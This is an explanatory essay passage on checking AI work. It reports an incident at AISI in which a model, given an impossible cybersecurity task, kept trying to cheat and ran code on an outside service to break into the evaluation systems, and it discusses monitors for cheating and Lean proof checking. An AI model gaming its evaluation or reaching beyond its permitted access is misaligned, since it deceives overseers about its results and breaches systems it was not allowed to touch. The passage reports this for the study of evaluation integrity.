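In an incident at AISI, a configuration error made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. If the model had got in and changed the result, the records might have shown the impossible task as solved.

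AISI used an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts. Adding deliberately impossible tasks would be useful, since a model could pass one only by cheating or because the check was faulty.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a check can cover the whole argument, not just its result. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a Lean proof of a theorem that Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006. The theorem says that for algebras built up in layers, a certain measure of growth is never strictly between 2 and 3.

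Three missing theorems blocked the route taken by the published proof, so the model found another. A test that used the published proof as its reference annotation and scored agreement with it would have penalised a valid argument. The Lean checker doesn't need such a reference because it verifies the steps themselves.

A proof checker reduces Wen and colleagues' b to zero, since invalid reasoning never earns a reward. The proof is both the reasoning and the answer, so the model can't get one right and the other wrong. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the intended theorem, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

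A reader can trust the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. The model may have tried hundreds of failed approaches, or reached the key idea through a computation that no one could follow. But Lean doesn't check any summary the model writes of how it found the proof, and that summary could be as inaccurate as Claude's account of carrying the 1.
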